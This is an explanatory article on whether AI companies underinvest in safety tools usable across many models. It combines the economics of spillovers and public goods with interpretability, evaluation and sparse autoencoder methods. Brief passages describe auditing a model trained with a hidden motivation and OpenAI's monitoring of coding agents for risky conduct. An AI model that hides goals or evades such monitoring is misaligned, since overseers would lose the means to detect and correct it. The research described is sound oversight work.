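# Do AI companies invest too little in safety tools that everyone could use?

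## What is a general-purpose safety tool, and when is there too little investment in it?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm through accidents, misuse, or behavior their developers did not intend. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, fund part of this research, as do governments, universities and charities. The labs also fund capability research, which aims to make models more capable and competes with safety research for staff and computing power.

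A general-purpose safety tool is a method, program or body of knowledge that reduces risk in many AI models, including models its inventor does not own, rather than in a single product. Economists have long argued that people who invent widely usable things earn only part of the value they create, and so invent too few of them. If that holds for AI, companies will invest too little in the safety work that could help the most models.

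### Tools that work on many models

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which people cannot read directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a method for turning activations into sentences. Anthropic trains one copy of a model to write a short text about an activation and another copy to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for bringing the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

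To test the new tool, Anthropic's researchers gave a version of Claude a hidden motivation and had an auditor look for it without access to the training data that produced it. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it. The tool helped, but the auditor still failed most of the time, and the tool's explanations sometimes include invented details.

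The method isn't specific to Claude. Anthropic released the code, and *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) described versions running on Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Lin and Chanin host these versions on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability work. Each model needs its own trained pair, so the method has a refitting cost, which is the cost of making an existing safety tool work on a new model.

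In the same project, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the tool helped researchers find the training data responsible. Unlike the tool, the corrected data helps only one model. A filter that a company tunes to one chatbot's typical failures is just as narrow. Economists would call either one a focused invention, meaning one that is useful only in a narrow field.

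Evaluation tools are the software and test sets people use to measure what a model can do and how it behaves. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released a toolkit called Inspect in May 2024 and later described its use in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests that run on any model. METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect.

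Oversight infrastructure means systems that log, monitor and review what AI models do in use. OpenAI runs such a system on its internal coding agents, programs that write and run code with some independence. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a language model reads the record of each session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning and its use of other software, and sends suspicious cases to people for review.

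This last example is only partly general-purpose. Another company could copy the combination of logs, automated reviewer and human check, but OpenAI's system also looks for breaches of OpenAI's own security and compliance rules, and a second company would have to write its own rules. NIST, the US standards agency, found the field fragmented in its 2026 report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which drew on three workshops and a literature review. This is consistent with companies each building their own tools, though the field may still be well funded.

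### What counts as too little

The private return on research is the benefit to the firm that pays for it, and the social return is the benefit to everyone, including that firm. Underinvestment occurs when spending stops even though one more dollar would bring society more than a dollar of benefit.

Under this definition, whether a lab invests too little depends on what its next dollar would achieve, not on its total budget. A lab could spend a billion dollars on safety and still underinvest if the next million would prevent great harm, and another could spend very little and be right to stop if its remaining ideas were poor. Environmental economists reason about pollution in the same way. *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) compares the cost of removing a little more pollution with the benefit of a slightly cleaner environment, and accepts that some emissions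 are too expensive to remove.

Underinvestment is hard to demonstrate because a budget is much easier to observe than the value of spending one more dollar. Direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking at the start of 2025, according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of research on AI risks. The report's case for concern relied on economic principles and evidence from other fields.

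### Is safety knowledge a public good?

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others (it is "non-rival") and nobody can shut others out (it is "non-excludable"). Clean air is the usual example. A good that is non-rival but excludable, such as a subscription journal, is a club good.

Safety knowledge easily passes the first test. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, announced that it would retire its own evaluation software. Its switch to Inspect did not reduce AISI's or METR's ability to use the tool. Apollo said it had considered a shared tool partly to avoid duplicated effort. According to AISI, every team that attempts serious evaluation builds much of the supporting infrastructure from scratch. Extra users can also improve a tool, and more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's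 code.

Safety knowledge does less well on the second test, because a company can publish a general description of its monitoring system and keep the code to itself. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues acknowledged that intellectual property protections can restrict safety techniques for a time. But they argued that the knowledge ultimately influences practice across the field, citing the field's habit of publishing papers and code openly. They also observed that safety measures are often entangled with capabilities, which gives their owners a motive to hold them back, so this habit could change. While a technique stays secret, the knowledge is a club good that perhaps only one company can use.

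However, Blomquist and colleagues counted the inputs (computing power, research funding and specialist staff) as both rival and excludable. An interpretability researcher who spends a year at one lab, for example, cannot spend that year at another. Producing the knowledge therefore takes a lot of resources, even though sharing it takes few.

Secrecy also raises appropriability, which is how much of an invention's value its inventor can capture through sales, licences, secrecy or a lead in time. If safer models win customers, a firm may therefore have more reason to build a safety tool that it can keep to itself. But other firms' models then go without a tool that they could have used at little extra cost.

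### Unpaid harm and unpaid help

Two separate reasons could lead a firm to stop too early, and writers on AI often run them together.

The harm externality is the damage a firm's AI does to people outside the firm that the firm does not pay for. In an example from Jaffe and colleagues, a factory owner economises on labour and steel because they cost money, but has no such reason to limit pollution. Buyers can push a company to make its product safe for them, at least where they can judge how safe it is, but this pressure does less to protect bystanders. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of a vehicle whose failure injures pedestrians and other drivers as well as its occupants.

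A knowledge spillover is a benefit that others get from a firm's research without paying for it. If a lab publishes an interpretability method and a rival uses it to catch a dangerous fault, the rival and the public gain, but the lab may earn nothing.

Either problem can exist without the other. If courts made every AI company pay in full for the damage its models did, the harm externality would be gone, but a company deciding whether to build a new monitoring tool would still ignore the good the tool could do on its rivals' models. If only one company trained AI models, it would have no rivals to learn from its research, but it would still have little reason to count the harm to bystanders.

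When both problems are present, they compound. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that, without public policy, technology for reducing pollution is "doubly underprovided by markets". They also noted that firms can spend more on research than is best for society, because part of what a firm gains from research is profit taken from competitors. They judged from earlier evidence that spillovers outweigh this effect, but that evidence came from research and development in general, and AI safety might differ.

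The public-good argument for AI safety tends to fail to separate the two reasons for underinvestment, spillovers and external harm. Blomquist and colleagues wrote that companies cannot capture all the benefits of safety, that they can wait for others to pay for it, and that the harm from inadequate safety could be global. The first two points could describe either reason, while the third describes only external harm.

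Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguished small improvements to established techniques from exploratory research. Firms have extensively refined established techniques; his example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their outputs. Exploratory research has large upfront costs and results that others can easily use, so Trout wrote that "we should strongly suspect" it is undersupplied. He inferred this from the economics of research, without data on safety spending. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and his article argues for compulsory insurance.

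*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) found in a theoretical model that the supplier of a language model may also invest too little in safety because the firms building on the model do not pay for the full value that safety work creates.

The most widely backed statement of the problem comes from the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report warns that market dynamics may create a mismatch between companies' incentives and the level of risk reduction that is best for society. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many potential harms fall on third parties. In the report's example, a system helps someone make sexual images of a person without consent,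 and the harm to the victim does not appear in the cost of developing the product.

Bengio and colleagues added two conditions that make the problem worse. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one, and it is unclear whether existing liability law suits AI, since responsibility is spread over developers, application builders and users. They do not discuss knowledge spillovers as a market failure. Taken alone, their account supports making firms bear more of the harm they cause, which would not remove the spillover.

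### A worked example

An invented example shows how the two gaps combine. Suppose that a firm can spend X million dollars on a safety tool, which would then prevent 100·ln(1+X) million dollars of harm to society. The next dollar of spending brings society 100/(1+X) dollars of benefit, an amount that shrinks as spending grows. Society does best if spending continues until the next dollar brings only one dollar of benefit, which happens at X = 99.

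Only 25% of the tool's use is on the firm's own models, and the firm would bear only 20% of the harm that the tool prevents there. It therefore counts 20% of 25%, or 5%, of the tool's benefit. The next dollar is worth 5/(1+X) dollars to the firm, so it stops spending at X = 4, where that value falls to $1.

| What the firm counts | Share of the benefit | Spending ($ million) | Benefit to society of the next dollar |
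|---|---|---|---|
| Its own share of the harm, on its own models | 5% | 4 | $20 |
| Its own share of the harm, on all models (no spillover gap) | 20% | 19 | $5 |
| All of the harm, on its own models (no harm gap) | 25% | 24 | $4 |
| All of the harm, on all models | 100% | 99 | $1 |

Closing the spillover gap alone adds 15 to the firm's spending, and closing the harm gap alone adds 20. Closing both adds 95, because the shares multiply and each remedy therefore adds more when the other is in place. A firm acting on its private return would never spend 99 unaided, because it would gain only about 23 from the tool.

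The example also shows why large total benefits are weak evidence that a firm invests too little. If the firm spent 150, society would gain about 502, more than three times the cost. But the last dollar would return only about 66 cents, so 150 is too much.

These results assume that the benefit curve flattens slowly as spending rises and that rivals pay no licence fees. If nearly all of a tool's benefit came from the first few million dollars, even a firm with a small share might spend close to the right amount. If rivals paid to use the tool, the firm would count more than 25% of the tool's use, and the spillover gap would narrow.

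Multiplying the shares assumes that the firm gains nothing when the tool makes a rival's model safer, but the firm might gain or lose. Trout recalled that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged the whole American nuclear industry, and a competitor's disaster might likewise hurt an AI company. The company might also lose customers to a competitor whose product had become safer.

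Finally, in the example, only the firm spends money on the tool. If a government institute had already put 4 million dollars into it, the firm would add nothing, since the next dollar would be worth no more than a dollar to it, and total spending would stay at 4 million. A firm that spends nothing on a tool may be relying on someone else's work, so whether society has too little of the tool depends on total spending. Apollo presumably spends less on basic evaluation software now that it uses Inspect, and that saving harms no one.

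## Why do inventors of widely usable things earn only part of their value?

In the worked example, the firm ignored three quarters of the tool's use because that use took place on other firms' models. Economists have studied this kind of shortfall since the late 1950s, mostly in chemistry, electronics and computing. They have found two separate causes, and a remedy for one can be useless against the other. An inventor may be unable to charge for all the good an invention does, or may not know, when deciding whether to go ahead, what other people will do with it.

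### Research is hard to sell

Richard Nelson made the early case in his 1959 article *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*. Basic research seeks knowledge without a specific application in mind, so the people who pay for it cannot know in which field the results will be useful. Nelson retold the story of Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of cholera. The birds fell ill and recovered. Not wanting to waste them, Pasteur later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, but they stayed healthy. He then redirected his research to find out why.

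A firm that pays for scientific research may find that the result is worth a great deal to somebody else and very little to itself. Nelson thought this would happen often, because scientific findings are mainly used in further research. He also argued that a company that has to survive the next few years will put a low value on profits that might take twenty years to arrive.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, generalised the argument by treating every invention as information. Like safety knowledge, information is expensive to produce and cheap to share. Once it exists, society does best if everyone who can use it gets it for the cost of passing it on. But at that price, nobody earns anything from research, and if the inventor charges more, some people who would have benefited go without.

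Charging more is difficult anyway. A buyer can reproduce the information and undercut the seller. Employees take what they know to their next job, and using an idea in a product reveals at least part of it. Arrow also described a paradox for buyers. A lab offered a secret method for detecting deception in its models cannot judge the method's value until it sees the method, and by then it has no need to pay. Arrow expected buyers would often rely on what similar information had been worth in the past, and so misjudge particular items.

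Patents solve only part of this problem. In Arrow's example, somebody discovers after long testing that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might let the discoverer charge everyone who uses the metal for that reason. But the discovery also prompts another inventor to test chemically related metals, and any success is partly due to the original work. A law that made inventors pay for every such contribution would be impossibly complicated. Arrow concluded that firms would invest too little in research overall, and that the shortfall would be worse for more basic research, because its output is useful only for producing more research.

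Arrow's other reason was risk. Research can fail, and researchers would try less hard if they were insured against failure. A large corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer, but Arrow called this an imperfect solution. Risk, unlike copying, would be a problem even for an inventor whose work was of no use to anyone else.

Even an inventor with a perfect patent may earn only part of an invention's value. Arrow proved this in general, and a made-up example shows how it works. Suppose competing firms make a product for $10 a unit, and buyers want 16 − p units at a price of p dollars, so they buy 6. An inventor finds a cheaper way to make the product and charges the firms a royalty on each unit.

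| | Moderate invention | Radical invention |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost with the new method | $8 | $2 |
| Most profitable royalty per unit | $2 | $7 |
| Price to buyers | $10 | $9 |
| Inventor's income | $12 | $49 |
| Benefit to society if the method were free | $14 | $80 |
| Inventor's income as a share of that benefit | 86% | 61% |

The firms can go back to the old method, so the inventor of the moderate improvement cannot charge more than $2. The inventor of the radical one earns the most by letting the price fall to $9, because sales then rise. Buyers get part of the saving without paying for it, and another part is lost because the royalty keeps the price above cost. Arrow tentatively inferred a bias against major inventions. However, his result concerns how much an invention saves within one industry, not how many industries can use it.

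### When users are inventors too

In a 1995 paper, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described what they called general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors. These technologies spread through much of the economy and have a lot of room for improvement. They also have "innovational complementarities", which means that improving the technology makes it more worthwhile to invent things that use it, and those inventions in turn make it more worthwhile to improve the technology.

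A better computer chip lets a hearing-aid company design a better product, but the chipmaker counts only the extra money it gets from selling chips. A better hearing aid creates demand for better chips, but its designer does not count the chipmaker's profit. Each company therefore invents less than it would if the two shared all their gains. When demand from hearing aids leads to better chips, a radio maker also benefits, though it may never have dealt with the hearing-aid company.

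Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that arm's-length dealing between the inventor of such a technology and its users may bring innovation that is "too little, too late". The chipmaker also has to guess which devices other people will design, while the designers have to guess what chips will be able to do. If both sides guess cautiously, progress slows for everybody.

Inventors of tools less important than the steam engine also face this problem. In *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies*, Tassey, an economist at NIST, described what he called infratechnologies, the technical tools that an industry needs to do research, control production and sell complicated goods. Many become industry standards. Tassey argued that research, production and marketing would all cost much more without them, and that they have a large public-good element. AI evaluation tools look more like infratechnologies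 than like a new steam engine, provided that they carry over from one model to another.

### Weak capture and ignorance of later uses

The chipmaker in this example at least knows that hearing aids exist. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, asked what happens when an inventor does not know about the most valuable later use, perhaps because nobody has invented it yet. He set out a simple model with two inventions, A and B, that are worth more together than apart. The inventor of A expects to gain

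V(A) − r + λ·k·V(A,B)

V(A) is what A earns its inventor by itself, and r is the cost of the research. V(A,B) is the additional value from combining A with B. The inventor of A can claim a share λ of that value, for instance through a patent or by bargaining. The last term, k, is how likely A's inventor thinks it is that B will be found and will be a good match. Judging this takes knowledge of what other firms or industries might do, which Bresnahan called "entrepreneurial" and which an engineer who knows exactly how to build a device may lack.

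Suppose that V(A) is 40, r is 60 and V(A,B) is 100, ignoring B's development cost. The inventor would lose 20 on A alone, so whether anybody invents A depends on λ and k. If λ is 0.4 and the inventor is certain about B (k = 1), the expected gain is 40 − 60 + 40 = 20, and the research goes ahead. With the same λ but a k of only 0.3, the expected gain is 40 − 60 + 12 = −8, and nobody invents A.

| Share of the joint value that A's inventor can claim | Expected gain if k = 1 | Expected gain if k = 0.3 | Expected gain if k = 0.1 |
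|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.15 | −5 | −15.5 | −18.5 |
| λ = 0.4 | 20 | −8 | −16 |
| λ = 0.7 | 50 | 1 | −13 |
| λ = 1 | 80 | 10 | −10 |

With these numbers, the research goes ahead only if λ times k is more than 0.2, so either weak capture or ignorance is enough to stop it. An inventor who can claim less than a fifth of the joint value will not invent A, even with perfect foresight. Nor will an inventor who sees less than a one-in-five chance of finding B, even if legally entitled to all of the joint value.

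They also need different responses. When k is 0.3, raising λ from 0.4 to 0.7 turns the loss into a small gain. When k is 0.1, no value of λ produces a gain. Bresnahan wrote that offering the first inventor a larger share when k = 0 is "pushing on a rope", meaning that it doesn't help.

Giving A's inventor a larger share can also discourage the development of B. If λ rises to 0.7, B's inventor can get at most 30 of the joint value, down from 60. B's inventor might need 50 to cover a loss on B alone. In that case nobody develops B, and the larger share earns A's inventor nothing. Bresnahan thought this problem especially serious because B's inventor decides later, when A is already on sale and its possibilities are easier to see. He therefore favoured narrow patents or open systems in cases where ignorance is the main obstacle.

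For a technology with many uses, Bresnahan added up the λ·k·V term over all of them. The sum shows why an inventor might prefer a focused invention even when a general one would do more good. Suppose a focused project and a general one each cost 60 and earn 40 by themselves, with λ at 0.4. The focused project has one further use, worth 60, that the inventor knows about, so its expected gain is 40 − 60 + 0.4 × 60 = 4. The general project has five further uses worth 20 each, or 100 in total. The inventor is sure of one and gives each of the other four a 10% chance, so the expected gain is 40 − 60 + 0.4 × (20 + 8) = −8.8. A firm would choose the focused project, although the general one could create more value.

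This result depends on the made-up probabilities. An inventor who knew all five uses would expect to gain 20 from the general project and would prefer it. Wide usefulness lowers the private return only when it also makes the uses harder to foresee or charge for.

Bresnahan described two ways general-purpose technologies appear despite these obstacles. In a planned initiative, somebody knows enough about the possible uses to build the general technology first and wait for others to apply it. In "technological convergence", a term he took from the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, several industries first solve their own problems separately. Somebody later notices what the solutions have in common and turns it into a shared product. This second route resembles AISI's account of evaluation teams that each built much the same infrastructure before they had a common toolkit. It eventually produces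 the general tool, but with duplicated work and delay.

It is less clear that ignorance of later uses should count as underinvestment. In hindsight, the research stopped too soon because society would have gained from A, but nobody had the information to see this at the time. Bresnahan accepted that keeping everyone informed about everyone else's business might not be worth it, and suggested that society may have to accept such gaps in knowledge. The case for intervention is stronger when λ is low, since a funder could then see that a project was worthwhile and that no firm would pay for it.

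Nelson's *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006) makes a criticism that applies to any model of this kind, including his own early work. Inventors often do not even imagine the path that a technology will take, he wrote, so they cannot give it a probability. On that view, the inventor has no value for k at all, rather than a small one that better information could correct, so the threshold of 0.2 is precise only in the model.

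### How inventors keep more of the value

Inventors of widely usable things can still earn something from them, and Nelson described an important exception in his 1959 article. A company with its "fingers in many pies" has a better chance of being able to use whatever its researchers find. His example was the chemical company Du Pont, which expected to find a use for almost any breakthrough in a new field of chemistry. It let Wallace Carothers study long-chain molecules with no particular product in mind, and his work led to nylon.

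In Bresnahan's model, a diversified firm that would develop B itself keeps all of the joint value, so λ rises to 1. With k at 0.3, it expects to gain 10 from A, while a narrower firm with λ at 0.4 expects to lose 8. The diversified firm may also have a higher k, because it knows its own divisions better than it knows other companies.

*Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) tested Nelson's idea using 13,708 yearly records of individual French companies from 2000 to 2006. As Nelson predicted, companies active in more industries spent a larger share of their research money on basic research. The pattern held in a range of checks for other differences between firms and industries.

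In the same study, Akcigit and colleagues modeled an economy in which a basic discovery can have additional uses in several industries, but a firm can exploit only those in industries where it already operates. A firm in two out of ten industries could exploit a fifth of these uses, on average. After fitting the model to the French data, they estimated that, even with diversification, firms fail to take account of 68% of the spillovers from basic research across industries. They estimated that the resulting misdirection of research costs 4.6% of consumption.

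However, they estimate that the best possible economy would devote only slightly more of its resources to research than the actual one does. They find that firms do too little basic research and too much applied research, which aims at a specific, recognised need. The 68% figure depends on the structure of the model as well as on the data. Basic research also differs from general-purpose tools, since testing software can be useful to everybody without being basic science. Still, the result is a reason to look at what kinds of research firms pay for, as well as how much.

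Diversification also has a limit that matters particularly for safety tools. Du Pont could profit from an unexpected discovery by moving into a new product. A lab that invents a monitoring method can use it on all its own products, but many of the method's other uses are on competitors' models, and expanding into more products does not bring those uses inside the firm.

In a 1986 article, David Teece explained how inventors can profit even from things that are easy to copy. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) summarises his argument that the profit from an innovation often goes to whoever controls the complementary assets, the other things customers need before the innovation is useful to them. These include factories, distribution, service, a trusted brand and regulatory approval. Control of these assets matters even more if rivals can imitate the innovation.

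An inventor who owns such assets can therefore give an idea away and still earn money from it. A company that publishes a method for making engines more reliable may profit if it also has the best repair network. Hydari and Muzaffar think this applies widely in AI, where general-purpose models can imitate many specialised products. In their view, the main way to make lasting profits is to control the surrounding assets, including the means to review an AI system's output and take responsibility for it.

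But Teece's argument also implies that if another company owns the complementary assets, that company may take most of the profit. An invention that is useful in twenty industries needs complementary assets in all twenty, and few inventors will have them. So complementary assets do more to protect the inventor of a product with few uses, unless the same asset, such as a large computing network, serves many uses.

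Some private benefits of research do not come from selling or using the results. Rosenberg asked in 1990 why companies pay for basic research with their own money. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* gives two of his answers: taking part may be the best way to keep up with a research community, and in some unusual markets, such as one where the government is the only buyer, research can signal competence. In Bresnahan's formula, benefits like these would raise V(A), and if V(A) is high enough, the work goes ahead whatever the values of λ and k.

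The theory describes what profit-seeking firms would do by themselves. Arrow observed in 1962 that universities, governments and private individuals already carried out most basic research. Nelson later came to think it misleading to describe universities merely as a response to market failure, since they have their own purposes and traditions. Their research can at least partly make up for firms' weak incentives.

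### What patents show about private returns

To test whether general inventions earn their owners less, researchers need a way to measure how general an invention is. The usual measure is the generality index, which Manuel Trajtenberg and colleagues proposed in 1997. It uses the later patents that cite a given patent and asks how widely they are spread over fields of technology. The formula is

G = 1 − Σ (Nₖ / N)²

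where N is the number of later patents that cite the invention and Nₖ is the number of those in field k. (This k labels a field and has nothing to do with the probability in Bresnahan's model.) If a patent has ten citations and all are in one field, G is 0. If eight are in one field and two in another, G is 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32. If the ten are spread evenly over five fields, G is 0.8.

Dindaroğlu (2024), in *General Purpose and Focused Invention, Market Value, and Productivity*, applied this index to American manufacturing companies between 1976 and 1995. Within each broad area of technology, he classed the top quarter of patents by generality as general and the bottom quarter as focused, leaving out patents with fewer than three citations. He then compared each company's stocks of general and focused patents with its Tobin's q (its stock-market value relative to its physical assets) and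 its total factor productivity (the part of its output that its labour and capital do not explain).

Investors put a higher value on focused patents than general ones. When each company is compared with itself over time, a larger stock of focused patents went with a higher market value (a coefficient of 0.167), while general patents had no clear relationship with it (−0.072, not statistically significant). Dindaroğlu calculated that turning one general patent into a focused one is associated with a rise in market value of $0.24 million, in 1992 dollars, multiplied by the firm's q. At the average q of 1.76, that is about $420,000 in 1992 dollars.

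For a company with an average number of general patents, making all of them focused would be worth $6.7 million times q, or roughly $12 million. The average company in the sample was worth about $2 billion, so the premium is only about 0.6% of that. Dindaroğlu reported the gap between the two kinds of patent without a margin of error, so its exact size is uncertain.

These results fit the simple story, but the productivity results do not. Companies with more general patents were more productive, while focused patents had no significant relationship with productivity. The estimates imply that a firm that turned 10% of its focused patents into general ones would have about 0.23% to 0.28% higher productivity, and 0.39 to 0.52 percentage points more growth over the next five years. Dindaroğlu multiplied these figures by ten to describe a firm that converts all its focused patents, which gives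 2.3% to 2.8% for productivity and 3.9 to 5.2 points for growth. The estimates for the 10% change are more reliable, because the equations describe modest shifts better than a complete change of strategy.

The owners of general inventions were more productive than other firms, which would not be expected if all the benefits went to others. This suggests that owners do gain, but slowly and in a form that investors do not immediately recognise. Dindaroğlu's interpretation was that share prices respond to inventions with early commercial uses, while general inventions pay off later. On that reading, part of the problem is impatience, and a company with patient owners might invest in general tools without outside help.

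Bresnahan's model offers another explanation for the low market premium. Dindaroğlu's index uses citations up to 2006, but investors in, say, 1985 could not have known which patents would turn out to be useful in many fields. A low premium for general patents could therefore reflect a low k as easily as a low λ, and the study cannot distinguish between them.

All the results are correlations. Comparing a company with itself over time removes permanent differences between firms, but a company might, for example, hire a better research director who raises productivity and favours more general work. The estimates for later growth use patents from the start of each five-year period, which makes reverse causation less likely, but patents and research spending together explain only about 1% of the differences in growth. Dindaroğlu also measured output by sales, so a firm that can charge higher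 prices may look more productive.

As he pointed out, he estimated only private returns. A general patent might bring a small productivity gain to its owner and a much larger one to the rest of the economy, but his data would not show this. His sample also leaves out unpatented inventions, such as a safety method that a lab publishes or keeps secret.

### Social and private returns to research in general

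Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, tried to measure what society gains from research by looking at the whole economy rather than tracing individual spillovers. They imagined that the United States stopped all research and development for one year and then resumed the same projects. The country would save a year of research spending but reach every later level of income a year late.

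The ratio of benefits to costs is then (g/r)/(x/y), where g is the yearly growth in income per person, r is the discount rate, and x/y is the share of national income spent on research. The discount rate is the rate at which future benefits lose value when converted into today's money (in Bresnahan's formula, r is instead the research cost). For the United States, Jones and Summers used growth of 1.8% and a research share of 2.7%. At a discount rate of 5%, the ratio is 0.36/0.027, or about 13, so a dollar of research brings society about $13. They reported a return of more than $10 per dollar for standard discount rates. The equivalent yearly rate of return is 67%.

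The method counts failed projects and duplicated work, which case studies of successful inventions tend to leave out. But it assumes that formal research causes all growth. If research caused only half, the benefit at the same discount rate would be between $6 and $7. Jones and Summers also considered delays before new ideas spread, the cost of the new equipment that many ideas require, and learning on the job, which all lower the estimate. Health gains and benefits to other countries raise it.

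Bryan and Williams (2021) report in their survey of the field, *Innovation*, that the return still appears to be at least 20% a year after such adjustments. They say this holds for both the average return and the marginal return, which is the return on the next dollar. The baseline calculation gives only the average, and estimating the marginal return from it requires further assumptions about how quickly good ideas run out.

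Firms might also do too much research, partly because it lets them take profit from competitors, as Jaffe and colleagues noted. Bryan and Williams add that several companies may race to make the same discovery, each ignoring that its effort lowers the others' chances. We cannot tell from economic theory alone whether these effects outweigh the spillovers.

In a 2013 study of American companies, which Bryan and Williams summarise, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated the benefit of shared knowledge separately from the harm of lost sales. A firm can learn from firms that work on similar technology and lose customers to firms that sell similar products, but the two groups are not identical. The researchers therefore measured how close companies were in technology separately from how close they were in the products they sold. They found social returns at least twice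 as high as private returns.

They also found, according to Akcigit and colleagues, that smaller firms' research brought lower social returns because small firms tend to work in technological niches. This indirectly supports the idea that research with wider uses creates larger spillovers. But the overall estimates average over all kinds of research, so they cannot show how much larger the gap is for a general-purpose tool than for a focused product. None of these studies separates out research on safety.

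Tassey emphasised that a large gap between social and private returns does not prove underinvestment. In Bresnahan's model with λ at 0.4 and k at 1, society gains 80 from A, before the cost of developing B, and the inventor gains only 20, but that is enough for A to be invented. The gap causes underinvestment only in projects where the inventor's part of the value is less than the cost, and identifying those projects requires knowing what the firm would gain from each one.

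## How far does a safety tool built for one model work on another?

The spillover from a safety tool depends on how much work other developers must still do before they can use it. Suppose inventing a tool costs F, and making it work on each model costs a further r, the refitting cost. If one inventor shares the tool with the developers of n models, the total cost is F + n·r. If every developer invents it separately, the total is n·(F + r), so sharing saves (n − 1)·F.

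| | Cheap to refit | Expensive to refit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of inventing the tool (F) | 10 | 2 |
| Refitting cost per model (r) | 1 | 9 |
| Total for ten models, one shared invention | 20 | 92 |
| Total for ten models, ten separate inventions | 110 | 110 |
| Saving from sharing | 90 | 18 |

Either tool costs its inventor 11 for the first model. But sharing the first tool saves 90, while sharing the second saves only 18 because every developer still has to do most of the work. The economists' argument about widely usable inventions therefore applies much more strongly to the first tool. Some of the ten models may also be the inventor's own later ones, in which case a tool that is cheap to refit benefits the inventor again with each new release.

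Most available measurements are of r, which is how well a tool works when researchers spend little on refitting it. F is harder to observe because it includes years of research and failed attempts.

### Fitting a sparse autoencoder

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces its own activations. A single number in an activation usually plays a part in many unrelated ideas, so reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) expresses each activation as the sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, described how Google DeepMind trained SAEs for Gemma 3, Google's family of openly available models. For one layer of one model, the steps are roughly these:

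1. Run a large amount of text through the model and record the layer's activation at each word or piece of a word. Call one such list of numbers x.
2. Use an encoder to turn x into a much longer list, f(x) = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc). Each entry, called a latent, stands for one pattern in the dictionary. The function σ sets an entry to zero unless it passes a learned threshold.
3. Use a decoder to rebuild the activation from that list: x̂ = W_dec·f(x) + b_dec.
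4. Adjust the weights to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀. The first term is the rebuilding error. The second counts the entries that are not zero, and λ sets how heavily to penalise them.
5. Look at the texts that activate each latent and write a label for it. A language model can do this, and researchers can check the label by asking a model to predict from it which other texts will activate the latent.

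The Gemma 3 dictionaries have between about 16,000 and a million latents, and McDougall and colleagues aimed for only 10 to 150 of them to be active at a time.

The procedure and code for training an SAE work on any model whose activations a researcher can record, but the trained weights mostly don't transfer to other models. W_enc has one column for every number in x, so it doesn't fit a model with longer or shorter activations. Even when the lengths match, two models normally store different information in the same positions. Researchers therefore train a new SAE for each layer of each model. McDougall and colleagues did this at three places in every layer of five sizes of Gemma 3.

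This can take a lot of computing. Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much computing power to build the first Gemma Scope, which covered the older Gemma 2 models, as it had used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. It also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Gemma Scope 2 required about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much, and DeepMind trained over a trillion parameters for it, according to company figures quoted in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. Google's *Gemma Scope* guide still recommends the older release to people who study Gemma 2. Chanin has since released new dictionaries for the next generation of models in *Gemma 4 SAEs*.

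Those figures are for large suites, but someone with a narrow question may need only one small SAE. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes SAEs with 256 latents that each took a few seconds to train on one graphics card. The compute needed to refit an SAE therefore depends heavily on how fully the user wants to describe the model.

### Moving the fitted result

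Safety tools transfer most easily between a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and the chat model that a company makes by training it further. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports a test on a small Gemma 2 model in which researchers replaced the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction of them and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. An SAE trained on the base model added 0.863 to the base model's prediction error and 0.886 to the chat model's, a difference of less than 3%. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports a similar result for the 9-billion-parameter model, where base-model SAEs worked almost as well on the chat model as SAEs trained on it.

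*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the base version of GPT-4o, then applied it to conversations with the further-trained versions. McDougall and colleagues made their chat-model SAEs by adjusting the base-model ones, which was faster than training new ones from scratch.

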